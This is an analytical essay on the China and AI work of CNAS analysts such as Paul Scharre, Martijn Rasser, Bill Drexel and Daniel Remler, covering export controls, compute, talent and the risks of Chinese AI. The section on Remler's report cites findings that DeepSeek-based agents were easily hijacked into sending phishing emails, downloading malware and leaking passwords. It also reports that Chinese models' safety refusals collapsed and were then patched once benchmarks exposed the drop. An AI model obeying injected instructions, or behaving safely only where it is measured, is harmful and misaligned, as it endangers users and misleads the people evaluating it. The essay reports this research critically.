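# Paul Scharre and the CNAS technology program on China and artificial intelligence

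## Who are Paul Scharre and his CNAS colleagues, and what did they first argue about China?

The Center for a New American Security, or CNAS, is a Washington think tank that works on US defense and foreign policy. Michèle Flournoy, a former Pentagon official, and Kurt Campbell, who later became deputy secretary of state, founded it in 2007. It is bipartisan with ties to the Democratic Party, and a number of its people later worked in the Obama and Biden administrations. Since 2017 a group of its analysts, of whom Paul Scharre is the best known, has written about how far China has come in artificial intelligence, whether the United States can slow its progress, what allies should do together, and what the two governments should still discuss.

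Most of this work comes from the Technology and National Security Program, which Vivek Chilukuri now directs, and some comes from elsewhere in CNAS. Jacob Stokes, who writes on military AI and on diplomacy with Beijing, is in the Indo-Pacific Security Program.

Scharre led a special operations reconnaissance team in the Army's 3rd Ranger Battalion, with several tours in Iraq and Afghanistan, and then worked in the Office of the Secretary of Defense. There, according to CNAS's *Paul Scharre* profile, he led the working group that drafted Directive 3000.09, the Pentagon's policy on autonomy in weapons. He joined CNAS in 2014 and became director of its technology program in July 2017. *Paul Scharre Named Director of CNAS Technology and National Security Program* (Urwitz, 2017) did not mention China, but four months later the program published a long study of the Chinese military. In April 2021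 Scharre became director of studies, a role that CNAS (2021) said involved managing the center's research agenda, publications and research staff. He is now executive vice president. His book *Four Battlegrounds* (2023) explains US–China competition in AI in terms of data, compute, talent and institutions.

Martijn Rasser wrote the early policy blueprints and later directed the program. CNAS's web page for *Common Code* (2020) now lists him as the program's former director. Bill Drexel and Daniel Remler have both written on the dangers of Chinese AI. Drexel worked for the UN's migration agency and the American Enterprise Institute and did investigative research in Xinjiang, according to his CNAS profile. He has since moved to the Hudson Institute, another Washington think tank.

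A few terms run through everything these people write. Compute is the processing power, chiefly from advanced chips, that developers use to train and run AI models. A frontier model is an AI model at or near the highest capability available at the time. An open-weight model is one whose trained parameters anyone can download, run and modify. Export controls are government limits on selling goods abroad, here advanced chips and the machines that make them. The connection is simple enough: frontier models need a great deal of compute, few companies can make the chips that supply it, and so a government that can block the sale of chips, or of the machines, has a way to slow a rival. (Open-weight models spoil this somewhat, since no customs officer can stop a download.)

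### From military ambitions to chips

The CNAS analysts started with the Chinese military, not with chips. Elsa Kania, an adjunct fellow fluent in Mandarin, wrote the 2017 study *Battlefield Singularity*, and Scharre wrote its preface. Kania (2017) used open Chinese-language sources: government plans, press reports, technical papers, and articles by civilian and military scholars. She found that thinkers in the People's Liberation Army (PLA), China's armed forces, expected warfare to move from an "informatized" stage to an "intelligentized" one, in which AI would be critical to military power. They saw this shift as a chance to overtake the United States instead of following its path weapon by weapon. Kania cautioned that the PLA seemed to have no formal AI strategy and that its officers probably disagreed among themselves. CSET, a research center at Georgetown University, has also warned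 that official plans are poor indicators of how AI development goes in practice. Kania's study is good evidence of what some Chinese officers wanted in 2017, but much weaker evidence of what they could build.

Gregory Allen, another adjunct fellow at CNAS, made four trips to China in the second half of 2018 and met foreign ministry officials, leaders of military AI research organizations, think-tank scholars and company executives. In *Understanding China's AI Strategy* (2019), he reported that they believed China had largely caught up with the United States in AI research and products, but also saw weaknesses in top talent, technical standards, software platforms and semiconductors. In a Tsinghua University study, China had 977 of the world's top AI people and the United States had 5,518. Allen himself thought that, military uses aside, the semiconductor industry would probably become the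 focus of national competition in AI, because the most advanced systems increasingly depended on custom chips.

Allen also reported that US restrictions had brought the Chinese electronics maker ZTE close to bankruptcy, which convinced China's leaders that they needed their own chips more urgently than ever. Advocates of export controls have to address this finding. Many of Allen's conversations were private, so outsiders can't check them, and officials have reasons to choose their words carefully with a visiting American. As an example of careful wording, Allen himself cited Beijing's support for a UN ban on lethal autonomous weapons, which it defined so narrowly that the ban would have been useless.

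Allen ended by advising US leaders to concentrate on American competitiveness, because they have more powerful tools for influencing it than for influencing China's. Rasser followed that advice in most of his first big report, but he also recommended targeting Chinese chipmaking.

### The American AI Century

Before CNAS, Rasser was an intelligence officer and analyst at the CIA, chief of staff at an investment research firm, and director of analysis at an AI startup. In December 2019, he and several colleagues set out a national AI strategy in CNAS's *The American AI Century* (2019). When Scharre introduced it the next month, he said the United States had to lead in AI to shape how the world uses it as well as to stay ahead of competitors (CNAS, 2020).

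Their worry about China began with funding. The US share of world spending on research and development had fallen from 69 percent in 1960 to 28 percent in 2016, and in 2017 China overtook the United States in funding for AI startups. They also worried about espionage and the surveillance of Uyghurs in Xinjiang, where facial recognition gates control movement between neighborhoods. They expected this kind of surveillance to spread because China was already selling surveillance technology to other countries and holding workshops abroad on its digital practices.

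The argument about money is weaker than it looks. Rasser and his coauthors admitted that nobody had complete figures for what the Chinese government spent on AI. They relied on announcements, such as the plans of two Chinese cities for multi-year funds of 100 billion yuan, roughly $15 billion. By their own figures, five American technology firms spent $80.5 billion on R&D of all kinds in 2018, while Alibaba, Baidu and Tencent spent $9.1 billion. The claim that the United States risked losing its lead therefore rested on trends, since it was still spending far more, at least in the private sector.

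Their first recommendation was for Congress and the White House to raise federal spending on AI R&D to $25 billion a year by fiscal 2025, about five times the 2020 level, with priority for risky basic science that companies have little reason to fund.

The second was people. More than half of the top AI talent in the United States were foreign nationals. Skilled workers came mainly on the temporary H-1B visa, which had been capped at 85,000 a year since 2005. Applications peaked at 236,000 in 2017, and the denial rate for new applicants rose from 6 percent in fiscal 2015 to 32 percent in 2019. Rasser and his coauthors wanted Congress to raise the cap, exempt holders of advanced degrees from it, and reserve a share of visas for startups and smaller firms. They also proposed a new visa for graduate students in AI. The FBI and the State Department would vet each student, who would promise to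 work in an AI-related field in the United States for ten years after graduating. In return, the student would get a conditional green card without an employer's sponsorship, and could apply for permanent residence or citizenship after nine years of work. They also wanted consular officers to be able to refuse applicants who showed signs of an espionage risk, such as PLA funding.

The proposal that mattered most for later policy was to restrict exports of chipmaking equipment, the machines and software needed to manufacture semiconductors. China imported most of its chips and wanted to make them at home, but it needed foreign equipment to do so. The United States, Japan and the Netherlands held 90 percent of the world market for that equipment, and a single Dutch company sold the extreme ultraviolet lithography machines that the latest generation of chips requires. If the three governments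 jointly blocked sales, China would stay dependent on imported chips and Washington would keep its leverage. Controls on the chips themselves were to be "rare and targeted", which fits this reasoning because China would have less reason to make chips if it could still buy them.

This only partly answers Allen's point about ZTE. Cutting off the machines gives Beijing an even stronger motive to develop its own, and the plan relies on that taking long enough that the motive won't matter much. Rasser and his coauthors did address another problem. Chinese orders accounted for much of the equipment industry's recent growth, and American toolmakers use the profits from those orders to pay for the next generation of machines. To make up the loss, they proposed federal research money, help for US factories to retool, and a consortium of allies to share the cost of new chip plants, at $10 billion to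 $20 billion each.

### An alliance of technology democracies

Controls on equipment are much less effective if the Dutch or the Japanese keep selling it. Ten months later, in *Common Code*, Rasser, Arcesati and colleagues (2020) proposed a "technology alliance", a standing body that would include both countries. CNAS produced the plan with the Mercator Institute for China Studies in Berlin and the Asia-Pacific Initiative in Tokyo.

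The members would be Australia, Canada, France, Germany, Italy, Japan, the Netherlands, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States, plus the European Union without a vote. Rasser and colleagues first considered existing groups. They judged the OECD too big and diffuse, and the G7 about the right size but too hard to rebuild for the purpose. They left India out of the founding group because of its tradition of nonalignment and because Indian officials had seemed uninterested in informal talks, though they hoped it would join later. Under the plan, Taiwan, which makes a large share of the world's chips, would be a partner to protect rather than a member.

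The alliance's most concrete tasks would be to align export controls on chipmaking equipment and pool money for new chip plants in several countries. Members would also keep a joint database of Chinese efforts to acquire foreign technology, finance secure digital networks in poorer countries, resist bloc voting in technical standards bodies, and agree on rules for surveillance technology. Joint research would come later. Rasser and colleagues rejected a complete economic break with China as unworkable and wrote that putting China down should not be the overarching purpose.

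They wanted a lightly structured alliance, with no treaty and only a small secretariat and temporary working groups. Leaders would meet once a year and senior officials every quarter. Each member would have one vote, and any course of action would need consensus. Once the alliance had proved itself, members could consider looser rules, such as letting a few countries start a project that others might join.

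Requiring consensus is the weak point, because it gives a veto to every government under pressure to go easy on China. Rasser and colleagues themselves described how commercial and political interests had led many democracies to play down the risks of Chinese technology, and how Beijing had threatened Germany's car industry over Huawei. They reported a "remarkable alignment" on priorities, but it was among nearly 200 people who took part in workshops, interviews and a survey for a project on building an alliance, none of whom could commit a government.

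### What governments took up

Governments adopted the chip recommendations but few of the others. In October 2022 the US Commerce Department restricted sales of chipmaking equipment and advanced AI chips to China, going well beyond the "rare and targeted" chip controls of 2019. Japan and the Netherlands introduced their own equipment controls in 2023. Congress passed the CHIPS and Science Act in August 2022, with $39 billion in incentives for domestic chip manufacturing, and in 2024 the National Science Foundation began a pilot program giving academic researchers access to compute. Federal spending on AI research, though, stayed far below $25 billion. Immigration policy moved away from the recommendations. The ten-year student visa was never created, Congress left the H-1B cap unchanged, and in September 2025 President Trump imposed a $100,000 fee on new H-1B petitions.

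The alliance did not form either. The Atlantic Council's *Toward a Democratic Technology Alliance* (2022) was still calling for one nearly two years after *Common Code*. The equipment controls came about because the United States acted first and then bargained with Japan and the Netherlands. That bears out Rasser's premise that those two governments had to take part, but it counts against the idea that getting them to do so required a ten-country body run by consensus.

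It is hard to say how much of this traces back to Rasser. Similar proposals were circulating in Washington at the time. Jason Matheny and Ely Ratner, who both commented on the draft of *Common Code*, took posts in the Biden White House and Pentagon the following year. They could plausibly have brought the ideas with them from the paper, but their comments and appointments are just as consistent with both having held those ideas already.

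### Who pays for the work

CNAS takes money from individuals, corporations, foundations and governments, and publishes a full list of its supporters. Researchers at the Quincy Institute (2025), a think tank that favors military restraint, ranked it second among American think tanks for money from Pentagon contractors, at $6.6 million. InfluenceWatch's *Center for a New American Security* page lists the arms maker Northrop Grumman and the US State Department among the donors of $500,000 or more in fiscal 2020. CNAS has also received money from Amazon, which sells computing power, and from Taiwan's representative office, which has a stake in both chips and US policy toward China.

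Much of the funding for the AI work itself comes from people with other concerns. Open Philanthropy, a grantmaker that worries about catastrophic risks from advanced AI, recommended $5.1 million over three years for CNAS's work on AI policy. It also supported Scharre's own projects with $116,744 and, through another grant, paid for a working group of American, Russian, Chinese and European experts on reducing the risks of military AI. *Common Code* received a grant from Schmidt Futures, the philanthropic venture of former Google chief Eric Schmidt, who also invests in AI.

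In at least one case, CNAS drew on a private study funded by a sponsor for a public paper, which was about US drone exports. The embassy of the United Arab Emirates paid CNAS $250,000 in 2016 for the study, which examined the Missile Technology Control Regime, an agreement that limits exports of large drones. There is no such evidence that a donor changed a conclusion in the China work, and CNAS takes no institutional positions, so authors are responsible for their own. Quincy Institute researchers worry partly about subtler problems than bought conclusions, such as self-censorship and a filtering of perspectives that determines which analysts get funding.

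Rasser's proposals only partly match the donors' interests. More visas and cheaper compute for researchers would suit Amazon, but broad controls on chipmaking equipment reduce American toolmakers' sales, and Northrop Grumman gains little from grants for basic AI research. Northrop does gain from a general belief in Washington that China is a formidable threat, so readers should be most careful about the funding's influence on that subject. Anyone can check the 90 percent market share against industry data, but Beijing's intentions are much harder to establish, and it makes sense to want confirmation of them from analysts with different sponsors.

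## What does Four Battlegrounds say decides the competition, and has it held up?

In *Four Battlegrounds*, Scharre (2023) treats AI as a general-purpose technology, like electricity, that will spread into almost every industry. He argues that power will go to the countries that control what AI runs on and use it well. In *Artificial Intelligence and Great Power Competition, With Paul Scharre*, a Council on Foreign Relations interview about the book, he explained this reasoning through the history of industrialization. Britain and Germany industrialized quickly and gained first economic and then military power, while Russia industrialized late and had fallen far behind them by the end of the nineteenth century. Coal and steel output became measures of national strength, and governments were later willing to fight wars over oil. Scharre expects AI to have effects on that scale, though he called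 this a hypothesis.

So Scharre looked for AI's equivalents of coal and steel. Machine learning needs data, compute and algorithms, but algorithms are very hard to control, so he doesn't expect them to provide a lasting advantage. He adds talent, because skilled people are needed to turn data and chips into useful products, and institutions, meaning the companies, agencies and armed forces that use those products.

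The word "battleground" only really fits two of Scharre's four resources, compute and talent. A chip that goes to a Chinese data center can't also go to an American one, and a researcher usually works in one country at a time. Both countries can improve their institutions at once, since the Pentagon gets no worse at buying software if the Chinese army gets better at it. The same is mostly true of data, because copying it takes nothing away from its owner. For these two, the United States mainly has to improve itself.

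### Data and talent

Scharre mostly rejected the view, widely held when the book came out, that China would win on data because it has 1.4 billion people and a government that doesn't worry about their privacy. Companies hold much of the useful data, so their worldwide user base matters more than the national population. Facebook and YouTube each had over 2 billion users, while WeChat had 1.2 billion, and apart from TikTok, Chinese companies had struggled abroad. The Communist Party spies freely on citizens but limits what Chinese companies can collect, while the United States has no federal data privacy rules. Data also transfers badly from one use to another. Pictures of Chinese faces, for example, don't help a system recognize other faces or fly a fighter jet.

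Scharre's point that data from one sector helps little in another has held up better than the user counts, which matter little for language models that learn largely from public text. China does seem to have an advantage in some kinds of data. Kwan Yee Ng of Concordia AI, a safety consultancy in Beijing, lists "abundant sector-specific data" among China's strengths in Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*. By Scharre's logic, that data should help China use AI in the sectors it comes from, but much less in others.

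Scharre thought the United States had a huge advantage in talent. He said most of the world's top AI researchers came from China but didn't stay there. More than half of China's top computer science undergraduates went to the United States for graduate school, and 90 percent of those who did a doctorate there stayed. Beijing had more than 200 programs for recruiting scientists, and Scharre wanted better screening against espionage. But he thought cutting off the flow of Chinese researchers would be one of the biggest mistakes Washington could make, because a country of 330 million people can only beat one of 1.4 billion by recruiting from everywhere.

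DeepSeek, the Chinese company that released the R1 model in January 2025, is the obvious test. Amy Zegart and Emerson Johnston of the Hoover Institution traced the careers of about 200 researchers named on its papers and found that more than half had never left China to study or work. A team trained mostly at home could therefore build a model close to the frontier, which Scharre's figures gave little reason to expect. The finding doesn't mean the brain drain has stopped, because a study of a Chinese company's staff will miss the people who emigrated. American policy has moved away from Scharre's advice, most visibly with the $100,000 visa fee of 2025.

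### Compute and the gap between models

Scharre's boldest claim in 2023 was that without the best specialized chips, China "simply can't compete in the most advanced AI capability". Models like ChatGPT needed thousands of these chips running for weeks, and the Biden administration had just barred China from buying the best ones. China imported more than $400 billion worth of chips a year and made none of the most advanced ones. Taiwan made 90 percent of the most advanced chips and relied on American technology to do it, which gave Washington leverage over who could buy them.

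China is competing anyway. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka 2026) takes an open-weight model's score on a benchmark index and counts the days back to when a publicly available closed model first matched it. On December 3, 2026, the best open-weight model was Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot, and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 had reached the same score 93 days earlier. DeepSeek-R1 was 130 days behind when it came out. The research group Epoch AI, using its own index, put the average lag of open-weight models at three months in October 2025, and later found a lag of four months for the period since January 2026.

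These numbers may somewhat understate how far China is behind. Raschka notes that the leading labs may have reached the same scores earlier with private models. Public benchmarks are also easier to prepare for than secret ones. *How far behind are open models?*, a comparison on 17 benchmarks, found a gap of 4 to 6 months on public tests and 8 to 10 on private ones. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* gives that figure for GLM-5.3, the strongest open-weight model on Epoch's cyber index in October 2026. The UK AI Security Institute's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* found a gap of 4 to 7 months for slightly older Chinese models, down from 6 to 10 through most of 2025. However, all of these comparisons could overstate the gap, because they leave out any stronger models that Chinese companies keep closed. I would not put much weight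 on any single number, but none of them suggests that China is out of the competition.

Scharre's claim depended on China being unable to get the chips, and China got quite a lot of them. According to Parekh (2026), in the newsletter *AI*, Chinese companies used smuggled Nvidia chips, rented others in data centers just outside the country, and trained their models on the outputs of American ones. ServerNews' *Китай обходит санкции США через облака* (2026), a Russian trade-press report based on the South China Morning Post, puts the rented chips alone at the equivalent of about 1 million Nvidia H100s in 2026. So the expectation that the 2022 controls would shut China out was wrong, and nobody knows how Chinese developers would have done without these three workarounds.

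Scharre was much more accurate about the total amount of compute. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, report that 72 percent of the world's AI compute since 2022 has gone to the United States and about 10 percent to China. Huawei, China's biggest AI chip developer, produces roughly 1/25 as much total compute as Nvidia, because it makes fewer chips and each is less powerful. Somala and Bye (2026), in *How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?*, expect Huawei to improve substantially by 2030 but not to catch up, because export controls limit the most important ways it could expand. This supports another claim Scharre made in 2023, that the restrictions on chipmaking equipment were almost more important than those on chips.

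The book's four inputs leave out electricity. *In the AI race with the US, this is the one advantage* (Yew and Wen, 2026) describes how China's enormous power buildout could help it narrow the gap. The added power can help only if China has chips to use it. Huawei's campus at Horinger in Inner Mongolia, one of the largest data centers in China, has up to 286 megawatts for AI hardware. In *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap*, Cottier and Bye (2026) estimate from satellite images that Horinger has about 7 percent of the compute of Colossus 2 in Tennessee, the largest AI data center in the world. They expect Horinger to stay far behind until at least 2028.

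### What Scharre wants from chip controls now

By June 2026 Scharre (2026) had given up on keeping China away from the frontier. In *Losing the War of the Future*, published in Foreign Affairs, he called the state of the competition "essentially technological parity". He had already said in 2023 that China was in many cases only a few months behind, so his view of China's position changed less than his view of what chips are for. He now compares total compute to manufacturing capacity in the industrial age. Chinese developers can copy much of what an American model does by training on its outputs without permission, which is called adversarial distillation, but using a model across a whole army or economy still takes a great many chips. He wants the Pentagon to report how many H100-equivalent chips it has, the way it reports ships and planes.

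His position on selling chips to China has also hardened. In 2023 he approved of the equipment controls but had "some concerns about the chip restrictions themselves", which he didn't specify. He may have been thinking of the 2019 CNAS strategy, which had recommended continuing most chip sales so that China would have less reason to make its own. In January 2026 the Trump administration approved sales of Nvidia's H200 chip to China, though none had arrived by April. Scharre wants the ban restored. He argues that demand in the United States exceeds supply, so every chip sold to China is a loss for Washington.

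The two changes are related, because the chips China smuggles and rents could be enough if chips mattered mainly for training a few frontier models, whereas every shipment adds to Chinese power if total compute matters most.

Scharre also wants Japan and the Netherlands to tighten their equipment controls, because China has kept making progress with an older generation of lithography machines. He hopes these measures, together with action against distillation, could extend a three-month lead to 18 months.

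I think the 18-month lag Scharre hopes for is optimistic. In November 2026 Washington and the American labs moved against smuggled chips, rented chips and distillation at the same time, and on November 16 the Commerce Department issued an interim rule on remote access, the use of advanced chips in data centers elsewhere. Even after that, *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* (Ahmed, 2026) says Chinese models may lag by up to nine months, half of Scharre's figure. That is a trade-press forecast and could be well off in either direction.

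An 18-month lead is also fairly ordinary by Scharre's own evidence. He cites the political scientist Stephen Biddle, who found that opponents in land wars between 1956 and 1992 were on average less than three years apart in military technology, which is partly why Scharre thinks methods matter more than equipment. He would answer that the lead is meant to give cybersecurity experts time to fix vulnerable software and the armed forces time to learn to use AI. The value of the controls would then depend on how well the Pentagon uses that time.

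### The case against the controls

Nvidia has called export controls "misguided", and David Sacks, the former White House AI czar, has argued that it is better to have Chinese AI running on American chips than to give China a reason to build its own. Nvidia wants the sales, but the argument is a serious one. If Chinese companies can't buy from Nvidia, they will buy from Huawei, which can put the money into better chips. The United States then loses revenue and eventually leverage. Parekh cites a New York Times report that Chinese AI now relies heavily on Huawei, even though the first Trump administration set out to cripple the company. Chinese models have also stayed within months of American ones, so it is fair to ask what the controls have achieved.

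The best reply is that Huawei's main shortage is of manufacturing capacity, not customers, and the equipment controls are a large part of the reason. Selling H200s would take some business from Huawei, but it wouldn't make Beijing comfortable depending on foreign chips. Gregory Allen found that Chinese leaders learned from the ZTE affair in 2018 that this dependence was risky, four years before the ban on advanced AI chips.

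This is a good defense of the equipment controls but only a partial defense of the chip ban. The ban is worthwhile only if total compute matters about as much as Scharre now thinks it does. That is plausible, because American companies can train larger models and serve far more users. But China has roughly a seventh of the American compute and models only a few months behind, and nobody has yet shown how much economic or military power it loses by having less compute. On current evidence, I would rank the equipment controls above the chip ban, which is roughly the position Scharre held in 2023.

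### Institutions

Scharre's favorite example for the fourth battleground is the aircraft carrier. Americans invented the airplane, but by the Second World War this gave the United States no meaningful advantage, because every great power had planes and the hard part was working out how to use them. Britain was the first to innovate with carriers, and its aircraft technology was among the best in the world. But it put the Royal Air Force in charge of naval aviation, so the navy didn't control the carrier planes it needed. That slowed adoption, and by the run-up to the war Japan and the United States had overtaken Britain.

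He sees the US Navy making a similar mistake with drones. Deck space on a carrier is limited, so each drone takes the place of a piloted fighter, and the Navy turned its planned carrier drone into a tanker that refuels those fighters. Pentagon procurement is another obstacle. One machine-learning startup told Scharre that one of its first hires had to be a compliance officer, and the company eventually sold itself to the defense contractor General Dynamics. A 2023 program to quickly field thousands of cheap autonomous systems produced only hundreds.

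The Pentagon has moved faster with language models. It has made them available to three million people, more than one million of whom have used them, and it has a board that meets monthly and can waive internal rules that get in the way of AI. This is encouraging, but the number of users doesn't measure whether the work got better, and Scharre himself asks for detailed assessments of that. He also offers no comparable figures for the Chinese military. He thinks adoption matters most, but it is also the hardest part of his argument to check before a war. Britain's mistakes in organizing its naval aviation are clear in hindsight, but it is much harder to tell which of today's procurement reforms will look like similar mistakes in twenty years.

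Siddarth (2023), in *Reimagining Democracy's Defense*, thinks the book takes too narrow a view of institutions. Scharre calls on democracies to "advance a positive agenda for AI governance", but in her view he doesn't supply one. She asks what democracies should do about a few companies controlling the most advanced models, workers whose jobs AI disrupts, and the public's lack of real say in how institutions use AI.

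I think the book can explain what makes countries powerful without answering those questions, because its four factors could be right either way, but its recommendations do depend on the answers. Scharre wants the United States to lead partly so that it can shape the rules for AI, so it matters what those rules would be.

A dispute in 2026 also connected Siddarth's concern about legitimacy to Scharre's concern about adoption. The Pentagon wanted to use Anthropic's models for "any lawful use", while Anthropic wanted limits on domestic mass surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. The Pentagon then labeled the company a supply chain risk, and more than 1,000 Google and OpenAI employees signed a letter urging their companies to keep refusing the Pentagon's demands. Scharre blames senior defense leaders for mismanaging the dispute. If engineers won't work with the military because they object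 to how it would use AI, public legitimacy helps determine how fast the military can adopt it.

### Is there a race at all?

Colin Kahl, who ran policy at the Pentagon under Biden, doubts that there is one contest to win. In *The Myth of the AI Race* (2026), he separates the competition into several domains, including frontier models, computing infrastructure, influence over the technology and standards that other countries use, and AI in robots, factories and weapons. Leading in one doesn't automatically mean leading in the others, so he expects the United States and China each to come out ahead in some of them. In an earlier essay, *Winning the AI Race is More Complicated Than You Think*, Kahl and Mitre counted at least five races, including one to get AI into national security organizations and another to get it into the economy.

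*The AI Race Isn't Real* (Arbel and Tokson, 2026) goes further, arguing that the contest isn't a race and isn't worth pursuing. The publication Transformer traces how American technology companies have used fear of China to argue for military contracts and against regulation. (Its main funder is Open Philanthropy, now called Coefficient Giving, which has also paid for AI work at CNAS.) Transformer also points out that China's main AI strategy is about spreading AI through industry and doesn't mention artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that performs at human level across a wide variety of tasks. The Chinese government hasn't tried to centralize compute, which a serious state-led push for AGI would need. Several Chinese CEOs say they want to build AGI, but their companies invest a fraction of what American labs do.

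Most of this is evidence against the view that AI is a sprint to AGI with a single winner, which Scharre doesn't really hold. He writes about the "supposed 'AI race'" and thinks that which military adopts a capability first matters more than which country invents it. That view is close to two of the five races Kahl and Mitre describe.

The critics' account of China doesn't much weaken Scharre's case for restricting compute, because a country that wants AI in every factory and office also needs many chips, perhaps more than one that wants to train a single very powerful model. Their account does weaken the claim that the United States must forgo safety rules because China is about to reach AGI first.

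## How dangerous do these analysts think Chinese AI is?

Scharre worries mainly that China will use AI well, whereas his former colleague Bill Drexel started from the worry that China would handle AI badly and other countries would share the damage. In *China Is Flirting With AI Catastrophe* (2023), Drexel and Hannah Kelley, then a research assistant at CNAS, compared the risk to Chernobyl. During the Cold War people mostly feared nuclear war, but the era's worst nuclear disaster happened at an obscure power plant in Ukraine. A flawed reactor design and operators' mistakes released 400 times as much radiation as the Hiroshima bomb, and Soviet officials bungled the response. Drexel and Kelley thought that while governments watched the AI arms race, an AI-powered cyberattack might spread far beyond its target, or trading systems might crash a market. They judged the danger of such accidents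 "most severe in China".

One reason was optimism. Nearly four in five Chinese people believed that AI's benefits outweighed its risks, compared with 35 percent of Americans. Drexel and Kelley attribute this to "disaster amnesia," in which the government suppresses news of accidents, so the public can't demand changes and officials don't learn from them. After two high-speed trains collided near Wenzhou in 2011, the authorities buried the wreckage. Beijing also wants to lead the world in AI by 2030, and challengers tend to take more risks than incumbents.

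Chinese officials have also hidden past disasters or been slow to acknowledge them. In the 1990s at least one million Chinese people caught HIV from selling blood or receiving contaminated transfusions, while local officials suppressed early reports to protect their careers. The government hid the SARS outbreak of 2002 for about four months. It then spent $850 million to prevent a repeat, but still took weeks to acknowledge that COVID-19 could spread between people, and by then seven million people had left Wuhan.

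These cases are good evidence of how Chinese officials behave after an accident, but much weaker evidence that accidents start more often in China, because Drexel and Kelley didn't compare accident rates across countries. Their best examples of software running out of control were the 2010 "flash crash" on American stock markets and NotPetya, a Russian cyberattack on Ukraine that infected computers around the world. They also conceded that the United States faced a high risk of damaging failures because it was pioneering the new capabilities.

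In CNAS's *Catalyzing Crisis* (2024), Drexel and his colleague Caleb Withers made the argument more systematic by ranking crises according to how far they stretch a government. A catastrophe needs the highest level of state response and is at first unmanageable, while an existential event would overwhelm every state and end civilization or humanity. They wanted security officials to concentrate on catastrophes, such as AI-assisted biological weapons or a financial meltdown, because they considered these nearer and less speculative. They traced the risk to four sources: new capabilities, technical failures, the integration of AI into complex systems, and the conditions in which developers work.

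Drexel and Withers concluded that AI catastrophes had an "outsized likelihood" of originating in China. Their reasons (haste, censorship and bad crisis management) all concern how China develops AI. New capabilities are a reason to expect catastrophes to start in the United States instead, because American labs usually reach them first. Drexel and Withers also wrote that existing AI had not yet changed the risk of catastrophe much in any one field, so their conclusion was a forecast based on China's political history, with little evidence from AI itself.

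### Drexel's case for a decisive lead

Drexel turned from accidents to values in CNAS's *Promethean Rivalry* (2025), which covers four areas in which he thought the US–China contest would shape moral questions for everyone: norms of conflict, the power of the state, the ethics of genetic engineering, and catastrophic risks. He thought China had the advantage on state power because its government is a huge customer for techno-authoritarianism, the use of digital technology such as AI surveillance to sustain authoritarian rule, and no democracy had worked out an equivalent vision. He rated the prospects for cooperation with Beijing as negligible on state power, low on conflict and genetics, and medium-low on catastrophic risks.

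He used this to argue for a very large American lead. He expected a race to the bottom on standards if two countries were nearly equal and one wouldn't cooperate, so he thought the United States should pursue "decisive technical superiority" and spread its own AI faster than China could. He knew that AI safety advocates feared such a race, but answered that it was already under way and that no better alternative was feasible. He may be right, but a country that can't avoid competing can still decide how fast to move and how much testing to do before each release.

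By June 2026 Drexel, now at the Hudson Institute, had lost confidence in America's lead. In *Three Models of Sino-American Competition for the Soul of AI* (2026), he wrote that neither side was likely to gain a lead big enough for hegemony, since Chinese labs trailed by only months. He pointed out that America's nuclear monopoly lasted just four years, and he credited the Cold War victory more to clever diplomacy than to nuclear superiority. He now wants Washington to pay more attention to the values that developers build into AI, and to international controls that it could design to its own advantage.

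### Remler's *Red Lines*

Daniel Remler, who worked on AI policy at the State Department before joining CNAS, examines in *Red Lines* (2026) what Chinese models can already do for the Communist Party or for anyone who downloads them. He mostly leaves the risk of losing control of AI to other researchers because it isn't unique to Chinese systems.

Remler wants to measure the risk from Chinese AI in absolute terms, because a Chinese model that can run a cyberattack by itself threatens the United States whether or not an American model is better at it. He thinks constant talk of who is ahead makes officials complacent when the American lead grows and defeatist when it shrinks. He would prefer concrete goals, such as preventing China from being able to sustain certain autonomous cyberattacks until after 2028.

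He sorts the risks by the kind of power involved and by how the harm arises:

| Kind of power | Direct use by the party-state | Spread of Chinese models abroad |
|---|---|---|
| Physical force | Military modernization, including cyber operations | Hostile states and criminals using the models |
| Beliefs and perceptions | Censorship, surveillance, influence campaigns | Intelligence collection and party positions inside foreign systems |
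| Economy and technology | Industrial dominance | Dependence that Beijing can exploit |

The developers he assessed are Alibaba, ByteDance, DeepSeek, MiniMax, Moonshot, Tencent and Zhipu. (His executive summary has Baidu in place of ByteDance.)

On Terminal-Bench 2.0, which tests whether AI agents can solve software problems on their own, Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 scored 50.8 percent and Zhipu's GLM-5 scored 56.2. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 54 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 scored 65. Remler considers the Chinese models good enough for military planning and intelligence analysis, but does not think they are ready for use in battlefield weapons. Procurement records suggest that parts of the Chinese military are already trying AI for planning and intelligence analysis.

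Cyberattacks worry him more. On CyBench, a set of professional hacking exercises, several Chinese models could handle common tasks but needed human guidance for attacks with many steps, while OpenAI's GPT-5 could do some of a midlevel operator's work alone. Remler expected Chinese models to reach that level sometime in 2026. They probably have, because GPT-5 came out in August 2025 and Chinese models trail American ones by only months in cyber skills.

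DeepSeek-R1 scored 38.6 percent on a test of practical virology, against a human average of 22.6 percent. When Chinese developers switched to reasoning models, which work through a problem before answering, their models refused far fewer harmful biology questions. Tencent's refusal rate fell from 98 to 6 percent, ByteDance's from 96 to 7 percent, and MiniMax's from 34 to less than 1 percent. The rates recovered after public benchmarks revealed the drop. Remler infers that the companies patch their models to improve their published scores, which is plausible but hard to reconcile with his statement that they "have done nothing" about biological risks.

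Much of his best evidence comes from the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Commerce Department's AI testing body. CAISI found that agents built on DeepSeek's models were 12 times more likely than American ones to follow malicious instructions. Hijacked agents sent phishing emails, downloaded malware and gave away passwords. CAISI also asked several models 190 questions about Chinese history, politics and foreign relations and measured how often their answers repeated Chinese Communist Party talking points. American models did so in 1.4 to 3.6 percent of cases. The original DeepSeek-R1 did so in 9.3 percent of cases in Chinese and 0.9 percent in English. For an update released four months later, the rates were 25.7 percent in Chinese and 15.9 percent in English.

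Remler concludes that Chinese models get closer to the party line with each new version. His figures show this only for DeepSeek, the only developer for which he compares an older and a newer version. Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking, a later model, scored about 25 percent and Alibaba's Qwen3-Next about 14, so the newer models were no worse than DeepSeek's update. He also writes that leading Chinese models can handle about three-quarters of the tasks on a software benchmark, though he earlier put their score at about 50 percent. He relies heavily on DeepSeek-R1, which was almost a year and a half old by then, partly because so few people had tested newer models. That lack of testing is his main complaint.

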